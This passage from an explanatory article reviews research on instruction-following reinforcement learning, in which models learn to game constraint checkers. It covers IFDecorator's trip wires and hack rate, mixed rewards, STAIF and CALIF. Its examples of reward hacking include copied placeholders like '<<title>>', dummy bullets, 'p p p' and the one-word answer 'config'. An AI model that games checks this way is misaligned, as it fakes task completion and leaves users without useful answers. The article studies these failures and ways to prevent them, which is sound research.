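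Separating the task from the constraint may help. In a second version of IFBench, the model is given a finished answer and must rewrite it to satisfy the constraint. After training on ordinary prompts, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct passed 71.7% of these rewriting tasks but only 45.9% of the prompts that posed the task and the constraint together. Training on a mixture of both kinds of prompt raised these scores to 72.9% and 54.8%. Rewriting at least starts from a real answer, although the checkers can't measure how much of that answer the model keeps.

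### A reward for usefulness as well

To reduce the damage, Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model that scores each response as a whole. If *V* is the reward from the checkers and *S* is the reward model's score, the final reward *F* is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

They chose a threshold of 7 because it was close to the reward model's average score over a large set of responses. A response that satisfies no constraint gains no points for being well written. A response that satisfies at least one gains a point if the reward model rates it above the threshold and loses half a point otherwise.

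In the photosynthesis example, let *V* again be the number of constraints that the answer meets. The values of *S* are invented.

| Answer | *V* | *S* | Rule | *F* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, compliant | 2 | 10 | *V* + 1 | 3 |
| Empty, compliant | 2 | 2 | *V* − 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Good, four bullets | 1 | 9 | *V* + 1 | 2 |
| Good paragraph, neither constraint met | 0 | 9 | *V* | 0 |

GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of +1.27, −0.12, +0.35 and −1.50. Training now slightly discourages the empty answer, which the checkers alone had encouraged as much as the good one. It also favours the four-bullet answer over the empty one, because the gap of 1.5 between the bonus and the penalty is larger than the reward for satisfying one constraint. Many users would agree with that order. But the policy can now also gain reward by breaking a constraint if doing so lifts its answer over the threshold,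 which should lower its IFBench score.

The scheme fails when no answer in the group is better than the empty one. If the empty answer earns 1.5 and the other three in the group earn 0, GRPO's adjusted scores are +1.73 for the empty answer and −0.58 for each of the others. The adjusted scores would be the same if an excellent answer had earned 3 in place of the empty one, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference. So on hard prompts, where compliant answers are rare, training can still push the policy strongly toward nonsense. The groups in this experiment had eight responses instead of four, which makes the problem less likely but doesn't remove it.

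Compared with adding the reward model's raw score, as Lambert and colleagues had done in their mathematics experiment, the threshold gives the policy less incentive to exploit the reward model's weaknesses, because raising a score further above 7 earns no extra reward. For the same reason, the policy has no incentive to turn an acceptable answer into an excellent one.

### Whether the result is a good balance

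After 1,100 training steps with the mixed reward, the model scored 86.1 on IFEval, 30 on IFBench and 31.6 on AlpacaEval. The table compares it with the other versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 DPO (starting point) | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Finished Tülu 3 | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 |
| IF-RLVR, checkers only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
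| IF-RLVR, mixed reward | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Pyatkin and colleagues call the mixed reward a good solution and say that the model scored "slightly lower" on instruction following than the one trained on checkers alone. On AlpacaEval the mixed reward worked as they hoped, avoiding 10.3 of the 12.2 points lost with checkers alone. But it kept only 5.0 of the 11.1 points gained on IFEval and 4.5 of the 19.1 gained on IFBench. The IFBench score was 30 instead of 44.6, which is more than a slight difference. The remaining IFBench gain amounts to 13 or 14 prompts out of 300, and some of that could be chance.

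The comparison with the finished Tülu 3 model is less favorable to the mixed-reward model. Tülu 3 started from the same DPO version and was trained cautiously on checkers for mathematics and IFEval constraints, with no reward model in the reward. It scored only about one point lower than the mixed-reward model on IFBench and about three points higher on AlpacaEval. The mixed-reward model's one clear advantage is 3.7 points on IFEval, whose constraint types both models had trained on. Someone who wanted a model that handles new constraints and still writes good answers would have little reason to prefer the mixed-reward model.

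Stopping the checker-only training early might also have given a similar result. If AlpacaEval scores fell in proportion to the gain on IFBench, a checker-only model that had reached 30 on IFBench would score about 30.6 on AlpacaEval, one point below the mixed-reward model. By the same calculation, a checker-only model at 86.1 on IFEval would score about 28.0 on AlpacaEval, 3.6 points below the mixed-reward model. The decline may not have been proportional, and Pyatkin and colleagues don't report AlpacaEval scores during training.

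Something other than the reward model may have lowered the IFBench score. The mixed run used eight responses per prompt and lasted 1,100 steps, compared with 16 responses in the standard setup and about 2,000 steps in the paper's typical runs. The checker-only run in the paper's comparison with DPO scored 30.6 on IFBench, so training data and settings alone can make a difference of 14 points. A checker-only run with the same data, number of responses per prompt and number of steps as the mixed run would show how much of the fall was due to the reward model.

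It is also uncertain how much usefulness the mixed-reward model regained. The reward model was trained on preferences from Tülu 3's training data, many of which came from an LLM judge. AlpacaEval also uses an LLM judge, so part of the improvement may reflect preferences common to both. AlpacaEval also provides little evidence about answers to prompts with constraints, such as the flower-shop prompt. Pyatkin and colleagues report no scores from their GPT-4.1 test for the mixed-reward model's responses to IFBench, so their results don't show whether the mixed reward would have solved the flower-shop problem.

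## IFDecorator and answers that satisfy only the checker

Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model to discourage empty answers, but they didn't count how many their policy still wrote. Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDECORATOR*, changed the reward differently and built a test that counts such answers. Their introductory example is a prompt that asks for a blog post title in double angle brackets, like `<<title>>`. A checker that looks for paired brackets accepts `<<The Future of AI>>`, but it also accepts `<<title>>`, which the model can copy from the prompt.

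### Four kinds of shortcut

Guo and colleagues observed four common shortcuts.

| Shortcut | Example |
|---|---|
| Copied placeholder | `<<title>>` or `[name]` where a real title or name should be |
| Dummy list | Three bullets with no real content |
| Trivial repetition | "p p p" when the answer must contain the letter "p" three times |
| Empty sections | "Section 1" and "Section 2" with nothing useful under them |

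The IFDecorator paper also includes answers from a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained without the paper's remedy. One prompt contains a passage about sports clubs in Plymouth, asks which basketball team plays there, and requires at least two placeholders in square brackets, such as [author]. The passage names the Plymouth Raiders, but the model wrote that "[author] loves [city] and its sports culture" and never mentioned the team.

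In another prompt, the model must say whether a review of a closed restaurant is positive or negative and briefly explain why. The answer must be in capitals, have at least two passages in italics and use the letter "y" fewer than three times. The model wrote "IT IS *ITALIC TEXT* OF *TEXT* IS SO *TEXT* OF THE DAY". It could have met the same constraints with a sensible answer, such as "NEGATIVE, BECAUSE *THE RESTAURANT* HAS *CLOSED DOWN*".

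### IntentCheck and the logical AND

The IFDecorator reward starts with two kinds of check on the constraints. Programs check formats and lengths, and an LLM judge checks requirements such as writing style. $V_H$ is 1 if the response passes all of them. IntentCheck is a separate LLM judgment of whether the response fulfils the request. If its verdict is $V_T$, the reward is

$$R = V_H \wedge V_T.$$

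The symbol ∧ means "and", so *R* is 1 if both verdicts are 1, and 0 otherwise. The IntentCheck prompt instructs the judge to check whether the response carries out the instruction, is coherent, suits the type of request and is safe. A single fault is enough for rejection. Qwen2.5-32B was the judge in most experiments.

The table compares this reward with the additive one that Pyatkin and colleagues used, for the same four photosynthesis answers. The scores are based on the assumption that IntentCheck rejects only the empty answer. The last two columns show the scores after GRPO adjusts them for the group.

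| Answer | Additive reward | AND reward | Additive, adjusted | AND, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, compliant | 3 | 1 | +1.27 | +1.73 |
| Empty, compliant | 1.5 | 0 | −0.12 | −0.58 |
| Good, four bullets | 2 | 0 | +0.35 | −0.58 |
| Good paragraph, neither constraint met | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | −0.58 |

With an additive reward, a response can make up for poor content by satisfying more constraints. Combining the criteria with AND prevents this. It also avoids rewarding an empty answer when that is the only compliant one in the group. Every answer then earns 0, so the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

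But the AND scores the four-bullet answer as low as the empty one, even though the user could easily delete the extra bullet. It also makes rewards rare on difficult prompts, so training depends on choosing prompts that the model can sometimes answer.

### Choosing the training prompts

Guo and colleagues started with about 21,000 instructions from public datasets and made them harder over five rounds, partly by adding the types of constraint IFEval uses. Qwen2.5-32B then answered each prompt eight times, and the researchers kept a prompt only if at least one and at most four of the answers passed. Prompts with contradictory constraints should be dropped at this step, since no answer can pass. After removing mathematics, coding and reasoning tasks, the researchers had 3,625 prompts for training and 200 for validation.

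Qwen2.5-7B scored 83.7% on IFEval after training on the selected prompts, but only 79.1% when the overly difficult prompts were left in. Even the selected prompts were hard for the smaller model. With 64 attempts at each, it produced a passing answer for only about 40% of them. GRPO used five answers per prompt, so in many groups early in training every answer must have scored 0.

DPO would avoid some of the risks of reinforcement learning, but on the same prompts it slightly lowered Qwen2.5-7B's IFEval score, from 72.6% to 71.5%.

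### Trip wires and the Macro Hack Rate

A trip wire is a test prompt that invites a known shortcut and comes with a list of patterns that show whether the model took it. On the project's web page, *Instruction Following Decorator*, Guo and colleagues compare trip wires to sting operations. The results are never part of the reward, so training cannot teach the model to avoid the listed patterns while still cheating in other ways.

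The Macro Hack Rate (MHR) is the share of trip-wire prompts on which the response matches at least one pattern:

$$\text{MHR} = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{x \in T} \mathbf{1}\Big[\bigvee_{d \in D_x} d(x, y)\Big]$$

Here *T* is the set of trip-wire prompts, $D_x$ is the list of patterns for prompt *x*, and *d*(*x*, *y*) is true if the response *y* matches pattern *d*. The large ∨ means "or", so a response that matches two patterns still counts once. The following example, with four prompts, is invented.

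| Prompt | Response | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Gardening blog title in double angle brackets | `<<title>>` | yes |
| Three uses of salt, as bullets | "bullet 1", "bullet 2", "bullet 3" | yes |
| Explain tides in two labelled sections | Two sections of real explanation | no |
| Film review title in double angle brackets | `<<a good title>>` | no |

The MHR is 2/4, or 50%. A human reader would probably say 75%, because the last answer is as empty as the first. It goes uncounted only because the pattern list contains `<<title>>` but not `<<a good title>>`.

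### Results

Guo and colleagues trained four models. Each cell in the table shows the score before and after training, in percent. IFEval is the strict prompt-level score. FollowBench tests prompts with one to five constraints and uses GPT-4o to judge the open-ended ones. Its score is the share of prompts with every constraint satisfied. The general average covers 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The hack rates come from chart labels in *IFDECORATOR*.

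| Model | IFEval | FollowBench | General average | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.6 → 83.7 | 52.0 → 56.1 | 67.0 → 67.2 | 25.6 → 5.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 79.5 → 87.4 | 62.6 → 66.8 | 75.3 → 75.3 | 14.5 → 7.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.9 → 80.2 | 53.5 → 56.5 | 56.4 → 57.6 | 11.3 → 10.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.2 → 85.4 | 63.3 → 64.3 | 83.4 → 83.3 | 31.4 → 17.2 |

The FollowBench gains are more informative than the larger gains on IFEval, whose constraint types were in the training data.

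In the paper's introduction, Guo and colleagues credit IntentCheck with reducing the hack rate from 14.53% to 7.60%. But those figures are for Qwen2.5-32B before and after the whole training procedure, so they don't isolate the effect of IntentCheck. Guo and colleagues also don't report how many trip-wire prompts they used. The drop would almost certainly be real if there were 1,000, but with only 100 it would amount to about seven prompts and could be chance.

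The better evidence comes from training Qwen2.5-7B with and without IntentCheck.

| Qwen2.5-7B | IFEval | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.6% | 25.6% |
| Trained with IntentCheck | 83.7% | 5.5% |
| Trained without IntentCheck | 90.0% | 27.6% |

A 22-point difference in hack rate would be hard to attribute to chance, even with only 100 prompts. Of the two trained models, the one with the higher IFEval score took five times as many shortcuts, so choosing by that score would have favored it.

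The untrained model's rate of 25.6% needs explaining, though, because the model had not yet been trained on these checkers in this experiment. Some prompts may be ambiguous enough that a model copies the placeholder by mistake, or some patterns may flag acceptable answers. Training without IntentCheck raised the rate by only two points in this comparison, so most of IntentCheck's benefit came from lowering the rate well below the untrained model's. In a longer experiment that used only programs as the reward, the rate reached a maximum of 65.7%.

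Guo and colleagues conclude that a penalty for drifting from the base policy can't prevent reward hacking, because hack rates stayed high with a penalty of 0.005. That is a weak penalty. In Tülu 3, empty text appeared with a penalty of 0.01 and became much less common at 0.1. The training setups differ, so the values aren't strictly comparable, but a stronger penalty might have reduced reward hacking in IFDecorator too.

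IFDecorator also criticises early stopping and mixed rewards for trading instruction following against general ability. IntentCheck has a drawback too, since the IFEval score was 6.3 points lower with it than without it. Some of those points may have come from empty answers that passed the checks, and losing them would not hurt users. Someone would have to read the IFEval responses to find out.

### Weak points of the design

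A low hack rate means that the model avoids the listed shortcuts, not that its answers are good. A model that wrote a fluent but false biography would set off none of the trip wires. Developers can also select for a low hack rate even when the trip wires are kept out of the reward. If a team trains ten versions and releases the one with the lowest hack rate, it has selected for avoiding those patterns, much as a company can select for Arena votes by testing many variants.

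IntentCheck covers more kinds of failure because the judge reads the request. But the reward then depends on a language model again, which can be biased and manipulated, as AlpacaEval showed. Requiring both checks to pass limits the damage, because a response that fools the judge must still satisfy the programs. This doesn't help when a response meets the constraints and the judge accepts wrong or padded content. The trip wires wouldn't detect such a response either, because their patterns describe ways to cheat a program.

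Guo and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B reduced hacking almost as well as the 32-billion-parameter judge it replaced. But a low hack rate can hide other problems. With the smaller judge, the trained model's general average fell from 67.0% to 64.7%, whereas with the larger judge it rose slightly. The smaller judge could reject placeholders but was apparently less effective for training in other ways.

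The averages in the main results also hide some losses. Llama's score on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, fell from 67.9% to 58.7%. On FollowBench's content constraints, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 57.6% to 48.8%, although the 32B model improved slightly. The loss on content is a concern because IntentCheck was meant to stop the model from neglecting content.

Most of the general tests have short, fixed answers, so they can't show whether the models' open-ended writing became more useful. On WildBench, which uses requests from real users, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 18.3 to 30.7. But the judge was Qwen2.5-32B, which had also supplied the training reward. The model may have learned that judge's preferences, and an independent judge might have found a smaller improvement.

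### Separating judged and checkable constraints

In *STAIF*, Hong, Cheng and colleagues (2026) train the model in two stages, which avoids combining the verdicts. The first stage covers soft constraints, such as an encouraging tone, which need judgment. For each prompt, the model learns to prefer a response that meets all the constraints over three others. These come from three altered prompts: one with half the soft constraints missing, one with all of them missing, and one with their meanings reversed. The second stage uses GRPO, with the average of the program checks as the reward.

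They tested whether this separation helps by training Qwen2.5-7B on all the constraints together. The scores are strict and at the prompt level.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences only, all constraints together | 79.1% | 36.9% |
| Reinforcement learning only, all constraints together | 81.6% | 41.3% |
| Both methods, all constraints together | 84.5% | 41.1% |
| Both methods, constraints separated | 87.0% | 44.2% |

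Separation gained about three points on IFBench over the best comparable method, or roughly nine prompts out of 300. Hong and colleagues ran each test only once, so the advantage could be noise. They also compare their method, STAIF, with *VerIF*, by Peng, Qi and colleagues, which combines program checks with a large reasoning model's verdicts in one stage. Starting from the same Tülu model, STAIF scored 50.3% on IFBench and VerIF scored 23.5%. But the two methods used different training data, so the 27-point gap can't be credited to separation alone.

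STAIF's second stage has no equivalent of IntentCheck, so "Light, light, photosynthesis" would earn the full reward again. The main protection is that the policy learned better habits in the first stage. Hong and colleagues argue that quality didn't suffer, because MT-Bench scores rose from 7.4 to 7.5 for Qwen and from 6.3 to 7.1 for Tülu. But these scores compare the original model with the result of both stages, so an improvement in the first could hide a decline in the second. MT-Bench also has few constraint-heavy prompts like those on which earlier models wrote nonsense.

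### Checking the content by program

For some tasks, a program can check whether a response fulfils the request as well as whether it follows the format. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (Xiao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes its benchmark for models that process images as "attack-resistant". The attacks are misleading instructions printed in an image, not attempts to cheat a checker, but the benchmark's grading method makes some kinds of cheating harder.

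In one type of prompt, the user asks the model to transcribe an image that contains a different task, such as a math problem. The checker counts the character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the response into the printed text. It accepts the response if this number, adjusted for length, is below 0.1. A response that solves the problem instead of transcribing it should fail, and so should a placeholder.

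For questions about charts, Xiao and colleagues pair a program that checks the answer's format with another that compares the number with the known value. When the model has to locate an object in an image, one program checks the format of the coordinates and another measures how much the model's box overlaps the correct one. In both cases, a correctly formatted answer can still fail the second check. That check requires a known answer, which a task like writing a blog title doesn't have.

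## Compliance and answer quality of frontier models on IFBench in 2026

In October 2026, Yoon and colleagues measured the compliance and answer quality of leading models on IFBench. For compliance, they recorded how often each model passed the checkers, using the loose prompt-level score. For quality, three LLM judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated each response from 1 to 10, and the quality score is the average of their ratings. Averaging ratings from three companies' models reduces the effect of any bias a judge has toward its own developer's models.

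Models with higher compliance tended to have lower quality scores. Yoon and colleagues also posed the requests without constraints to see whether some models were worse at the requests themselves. Every model in this comparison scored high. Adding the constraints lowered quality for all of them, and the models that passed the most checks lost the most. The paper's main example is DeepSeek V4 Pro's reply "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which scored 2.00, compared with 9.33 for its unconstrained explanation.

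### How Artificial Analysis uses IFBench

Yoon and colleagues warn that readers may mistake high compliance for a general ability to follow instructions. They point out that Artificial Analysis, whose rankings many people consult when choosing a model, measures instruction following only by compliance on IFBench. Artificial Analysis still grades the benchmark this way. It runs 294 questions five times each and applies the official checkers in loose mode, and no judge reads the answers.

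IFBench scores matter less than they used to. They counted toward the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's overall ranking, from August 2025 until 16 June 2026, when the company removed IFBench "due to saturation" (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It still publishes IFBench results separately. The current index has no test devoted to instruction following, but one of its most heavily weighted components, AA-Briefcase, uses LLM judges to check professional documents against task-specific criteria and compare their analysis and presentation. A model that neglects the request should lose points on AA-Briefcase.

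Saturation is a surprising reason, because Ai2 had written five weeks earlier that IFBench was not saturated. The scores it listed ranged from 54.3% for the lowest of the leading Claude models to 82.9% for xAI's Grok 4.20. By late November, the top score on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* leaderboard was 83.3%, for Grok 4.3, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 at 82.9%. All three models were available by June, and no model released in the five months since then had beaten the top score.

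High compliance and general ability don't always go together. In May, Claude Opus 4.7 had 57 points on the Intelligence Index, three fewer than the leader, but scored below 59% on IFBench. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that instruction following rarely improves as a by-product of training on coding and tool use, where most laboratories concentrate. The Claude models may have put the answer ahead of the constraint or may have miscounted, and the compliance score would be the same in both cases.

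### Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning

Frontier models differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show whether training on checkers lowers quality. Olmo 3, a family of open models from Ai2, allows a closer comparison because Ai2 released versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Yoon and colleagues compared three such pairs, and in each the later version passed more of IFBench's checks and received lower quality scores.

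*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning raised the 7-billion-parameter Think model's IFBench score from 28.3 to 41.6 and its IFEval score from 75.9 to 88.2. The model's AlpacaEval 2 score also rose slightly, from 50.6 to 52.1, whereas the Tülu model trained on constraint checkers alone had lost 12 points on that test.

One likely reason for the difference is that Olmo's training also covered mathematics, coding and general chat, with an LLM judge supplying some of the rewards. That may have kept the model's answers to ordinary requests from getting worse. Its answers to prompts with constraints could still have become worse without affecting its AlpacaEval score. Because the training included these other tasks, the Olmo pairs don't show that the constraint checkers caused the drop in quality.

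### How much of the loss was avoidable

The judges rated each response as an answer to the request alone, so a lower score may partly reflect an unavoidable effect of following the constraint. Suppose complying always lowers the score by two points. A model that complies 80% of the time then loses 1.6 points on average, and a model that complies half the time loses 1.0. The more compliant model gets the lower quality score even though neither wrote a worse answer than it had to, so this effect alone would produce some of the negative relationship between compliance and quality.

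Yoon and colleagues also ran training experiments, which make it possible to compare answers that all satisfy the constraint. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without step-by-step reasoning ("thinking"), and the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 DPO model. Each training prompt had one to five constraints. In the ordinary IF-RLVR runs, the reward was the share of constraints a response satisfied.

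On IFBench prompts where a model passed the checks both before and after IF-RLVR, its quality score fell by an average of 1.26 points. If the judge's scores are accurate, this drop was avoidable, because the model had already written a compliant answer that scored higher before training. On prompts that the model failed before training and passed afterwards, quality fell by 2.05 points. Some of that loss may have been unavoidable, since the earlier answer had broken the rule.

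In one case, the user asked for an explanation of a Python function without using any word more than five times. The base policy wrote a short, clear explanation that scored 7. After IF-RLVR, the whole answer was "config", which scored 1. Both answers passed the constraint check.

Yoon and colleagues report no human ratings. GPT-5.6 Sol alone scored the training experiments, using a prompt that mentions constraints in the same confusing way as the prompt Pyatkin and colleagues used. It is obvious without human ratings that "config" explains nothing, but the averages cover thousands of less obvious cases, and human readers might put the loss somewhat above or below 1.26.

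### The term missing from the reward

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain why IF-RLVR neglects the request. They start with *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*), the probability that the right kind of writer would produce response *y* when given request *x* and constraints *c*. Bayes' rule splits this into

$$p(y \mid x, c) = \frac{p(c \mid x, y)\; p(y \mid x)}{p(c \mid x)}.$$

The denominator is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect which one is best. Taking logarithms leaves two terms to maximise:

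$$\log p(c \mid x, y) + \log p(y \mid x).$$

The first term is high when the response satisfies the constraints, and a checker's verdict can be used in its place. The second is high when the response would be a likely answer to the request without the constraints. "Light, light, photosynthesis" scores perfectly on the first term and very low on the second, because hardly anyone asked to explain photosynthesis would write that. The IF-RLVR reward contains only the first term.

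A language model can estimate the second term, since it assigns a probability to each token given the text before it. Yoon and colleagues use the base policy, which they call $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and average the log-probabilities over the response:

$$\ell(y; x) = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Before IF-RLVR, Qwen3-1.7B's answers on IFBench had an average log-probability of −1.50 per token, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 22%. After IF-RLVR, the average was −5.91, or about 0.3%, and the model's answers were very strange replies to the requests.

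This average differs from the term in Bayes' rule, which is the total log-probability. The total would favour short answers because every additional token lowers it. The derivation also doesn't show that more likely answers are more useful. A small model may assign a higher probability to a common misconception than to the truth.

The penalty for drifting from the base policy already uses the base policy's probabilities, but it computes them with the constraints in the prompt. The base policy gives a strange answer a higher probability when the prompt includes the constraints that partly caused it. Computing the probability without the constraints shows whether the response still looks like an answer to the request.

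### Three regions of likelihood

Rewarding a model for higher likelihood creates another shortcut, because repetitive text is very predictable. Yoon and colleagues' method, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), therefore rewards likelihood only within a range.

Before training, the base policy answers each prompt twice, once with the constraints and once without. The likelihood of the answer written under the constraints sets the lower bound, $\ell_0$, and that of the unconstrained answer sets the upper bound, $\ell_1$. Both are calculated given the request alone. If *r* is the share of constraints that a new response satisfies and $\ell$ is its likelihood, the reward is

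$$R = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ r + \alpha & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } r > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The bonus $\alpha$ was 0.1 in the main experiments. Sometimes the constrained answer is the more likely one, so $\ell_0$ is above $\ell_1$. In that case there is no bonus, and a response earns *r* up to $\ell_1$ and nothing above it.

Here are the photosynthesis answers with invented likelihoods, a lower bound of −1.6 and an upper bound of −1.1. The last answer has three long bullets that use "light" twice and otherwise repeat "plants make food".

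| Answer | *r* | Likelihood | Position | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, compliant | 1 | −1.3 | within the range | 1.1 |
| Empty, compliant | 1 | −5.0 | below | 1.0 |
| Good, four bullets | 0.5 | −1.2 | within the range | 0.6 |
| Good paragraph, neither constraint met | 0 | −1.2 | within the range | 0 |
| Repetitive, compliant | 1 | −0.5 | above | 0 |

The empty answer gets almost as high a reward as the good one. If the first four answers form a group, GRPO converts their rewards into advantages of +0.98, +0.75, −0.17 and −1.56, so training still makes the empty answer more likely. On a hard prompt where the only compliant answer is empty, CALIF would reinforce that answer as strongly as IF-RLVR does.

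The bonus has much more influence when most answers comply. If a group has four compliant answers, three good and one empty, the checkers alone give them all the same reward, so the policy learns nothing. With CALIF, the good answers each receive 1.1 and the empty one receives 1.0, which GRPO converts to advantages of +0.58 and −1.73. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies the small difference, so a bonus of 0.001 would give the same result in this group. This may be why CALIF worked with every value of $\alpha$ that Yoon and colleagues tried, from 0.001 to 1.0.

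CALIF also takes little extra compute. It uses the copy of the base policy that ordinary training already keeps to calculate the drift penalty, so it needs no judge or reward model. The bounds can be computed before training starts, and each new response then takes at most one additional pass through that copy.

### Results in five settings

Yoon and colleagues trained each model with IF-RLVR and with CALIF under matched settings. The table gives the IFBench averages over the five settings.

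| Training | Compliance (%) | Quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| IF-RLVR | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

IF-RLVR raised compliance and lowered quality in every setting. CALIF kept quality at about the original level but raised compliance by only 7.66 points, compared with 17.95 for IF-RLVR. Some of that difference must have come from answers like "config", and users lose nothing when a model stops giving them.

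Stopping IF-RLVR early would also have limited the loss in quality. If quality falls in proportion to the gain in compliance, an IF-RLVR run stopped at CALIF's level of compliance would score about 3.85 on quality, well below CALIF's 4.59. The real decline may not be proportional.

CALIF compares less well with earlier Tülu experiments. It brought the Tülu 3 DPO model to 29.78 on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues had reached 30 from the same starting model with their mixed reward, and the finished Tülu 3, trained cautiously on checkers, scored 28.9. The training and test settings differ, so small gaps mean little, but CALIF has not clearly beaten either result on unfamiliar constraints. The quality scores come from different tests, so they can't show which method is better.

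Yoon and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol compare CALIF's and IF-RLVR's answers directly, in both orders to guard against position bias. CALIF won 1,065 comparisons, tied 213 and lost 222, for a win rate of 78.1% with ties counted as half a win. The win rate ranged from 71.8% for Qwen3-1.7B with thinking to 83.3% for Tülu. Length may have helped CALIF, since its answers from Qwen3-1.7B without thinking averaged 550 tokens and IF-RLVR's averaged 152. The comparison also uses the same judge as the quality scores, so it doesn't provide independent support for them.

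On prompts that a model passed both before and after training, quality rose by 0.01 points under CALIF and fell by 1.26 under IF-RLVR. On prompts that it failed before training and passed after, quality fell by 0.28 points under CALIF and by 2.05 under IF-RLVR. This suggests that most of the 2.05-point drop was avoidable too. However, models didn't pass the same prompts under the two methods. They passed more under IF-RLVR, probably including harder ones where even a good writer would have to sacrifice some quality.

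In one example, the user asks for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads in a list marked with "!?!?" instead of bullets. The base policy wrote definitions but left out the markers, and scored 5. The IF-RLVR model wrote the markers and the four names without definitions, and scored 1. The CALIF model wrote the markers with a definition after each name, and scored 6, so a model could evidently follow this constraint without lowering its score.

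IF-RLVR reduced answer quality most on prompts with constraints on individual words, which were hardest for the base policies. Compliance also rose most on these prompts, and the answers became much shorter. A very short answer contains fewer words that could repeat a forbidden word or be the wrong length.

Neither the judge nor the likelihood range guarantees accuracy. Asked to explain relativistic speed, the CALIF model wrote that the velocity addition formula describes how mass increases and time slows down, when it describes how speeds combine. The judge still gave this answer a 7 and the base policy's answer a 5. The base policy also assigned the mistaken answer a higher average log-likelihood than its own (−0.84 versus −1.25).

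### Why the range needs two bounds

To test the parts of CALIF separately, Yoon and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B without thinking on several versions of the reward.

| Reward | Compliance (%) | Quality | Likelihood | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| IF-RLVR | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
| CALIF without lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
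| CALIF without upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| Bonus that grows with likelihood | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |

Without the lower bound, an answer like "config" earns the same bonus as a full explanation, and the results are almost the same as with IF-RLVR.

Without the upper bound, very predictable text earns the bonus. Answers became longer, and quality fell by about half a point. Going far above the lower bound still earned no extra reward, which may be why the damage was moderate.

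In the last row, the bonus keeps growing with likelihood. The model learned to repeat itself, and its quality score was even lower than after IF-RLVR. Only 17.7% of its two-token sequences were unique, compared with 71.3% before training. The base policy gave these answers a typical token probability of about 51%, the highest in the table.

A weakness of CALIF is that it sets each bound from a single random answer. If the base policy answered the same request again without constraints, its second answer would be more likely than the first about half the time. A good answer whose likelihood is above the upper bound earns no reward, even if it satisfies every constraint. Good answers that follow a constraint usually have a lower likelihood, so they should exceed the bound less often, but the problem could still limit compliance.

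Yoon and colleagues checked how much the bounds depend on chance by sampling eight answers of each kind and calculating confidence intervals for their average likelihoods. They then trained with a narrower range, which gave 28.67% compliance and a quality score of 4.04, and a wider one, which gave 30.67% and 4.00. Both are close to the original result, so CALIF doesn't seem to need precise bounds.

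### A stronger penalty for drift

Experiments with Tülu 3 and IFDecorator left it unclear whether a stronger drift penalty alone would prevent reward hacking. Yoon and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with IF-RLVR at seven penalty settings, from zero to 0.05. A stronger penalty protected quality. At 0.05, the quality score was 3.98, the same as before training, but compliance rose only from 22.22% to 23.00%. CALIF preserved the same quality and raised compliance by 6.56 points, or about 20 of IFBench's 300 prompts.

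This makes sense because the penalty discourages every departure from the base policy, whether the new answer is empty or better at following the constraint. CALIF also improved compliance without any drift penalty, while keeping quality close to its original level.

### Judges as part of the reward

A judge could also supply the missing term directly, as in the mixed reward that Pyatkin and colleagues tried. Yoon and colleagues tested this with two judges, the base policy and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B. A response earned the 0.1 bonus if it satisfied at least one constraint and the judge scored it above that judge's average score on the training data.

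| Starting model | Reward | Compliance (%) | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B DPO | CALIF | 29.78 | 5.23 |
| Tülu 3 8B DPO | Base policy as judge | 28.11 | 4.64 |
| Tülu 3 8B DPO | Larger judge | 26.89 | 5.43 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | CALIF | 43.33 | 4.95 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | Base policy as judge | 39.33 | 5.23 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | Larger judge | 41.00 | 5.32 |

CALIF had the highest compliance for both models, and the larger judge produced the highest quality scores. That judge had an advantage because it was used in training with the same scoring prompt that GPT-5.6 Sol used in the test. Across compliance, quality and nine scores from rubric-based benchmarks, CALIF beat both judges on 10 of 11 measures for Tülu and 7 of 11 for Qwen. Several of the differences are smaller than the variation between test runs.

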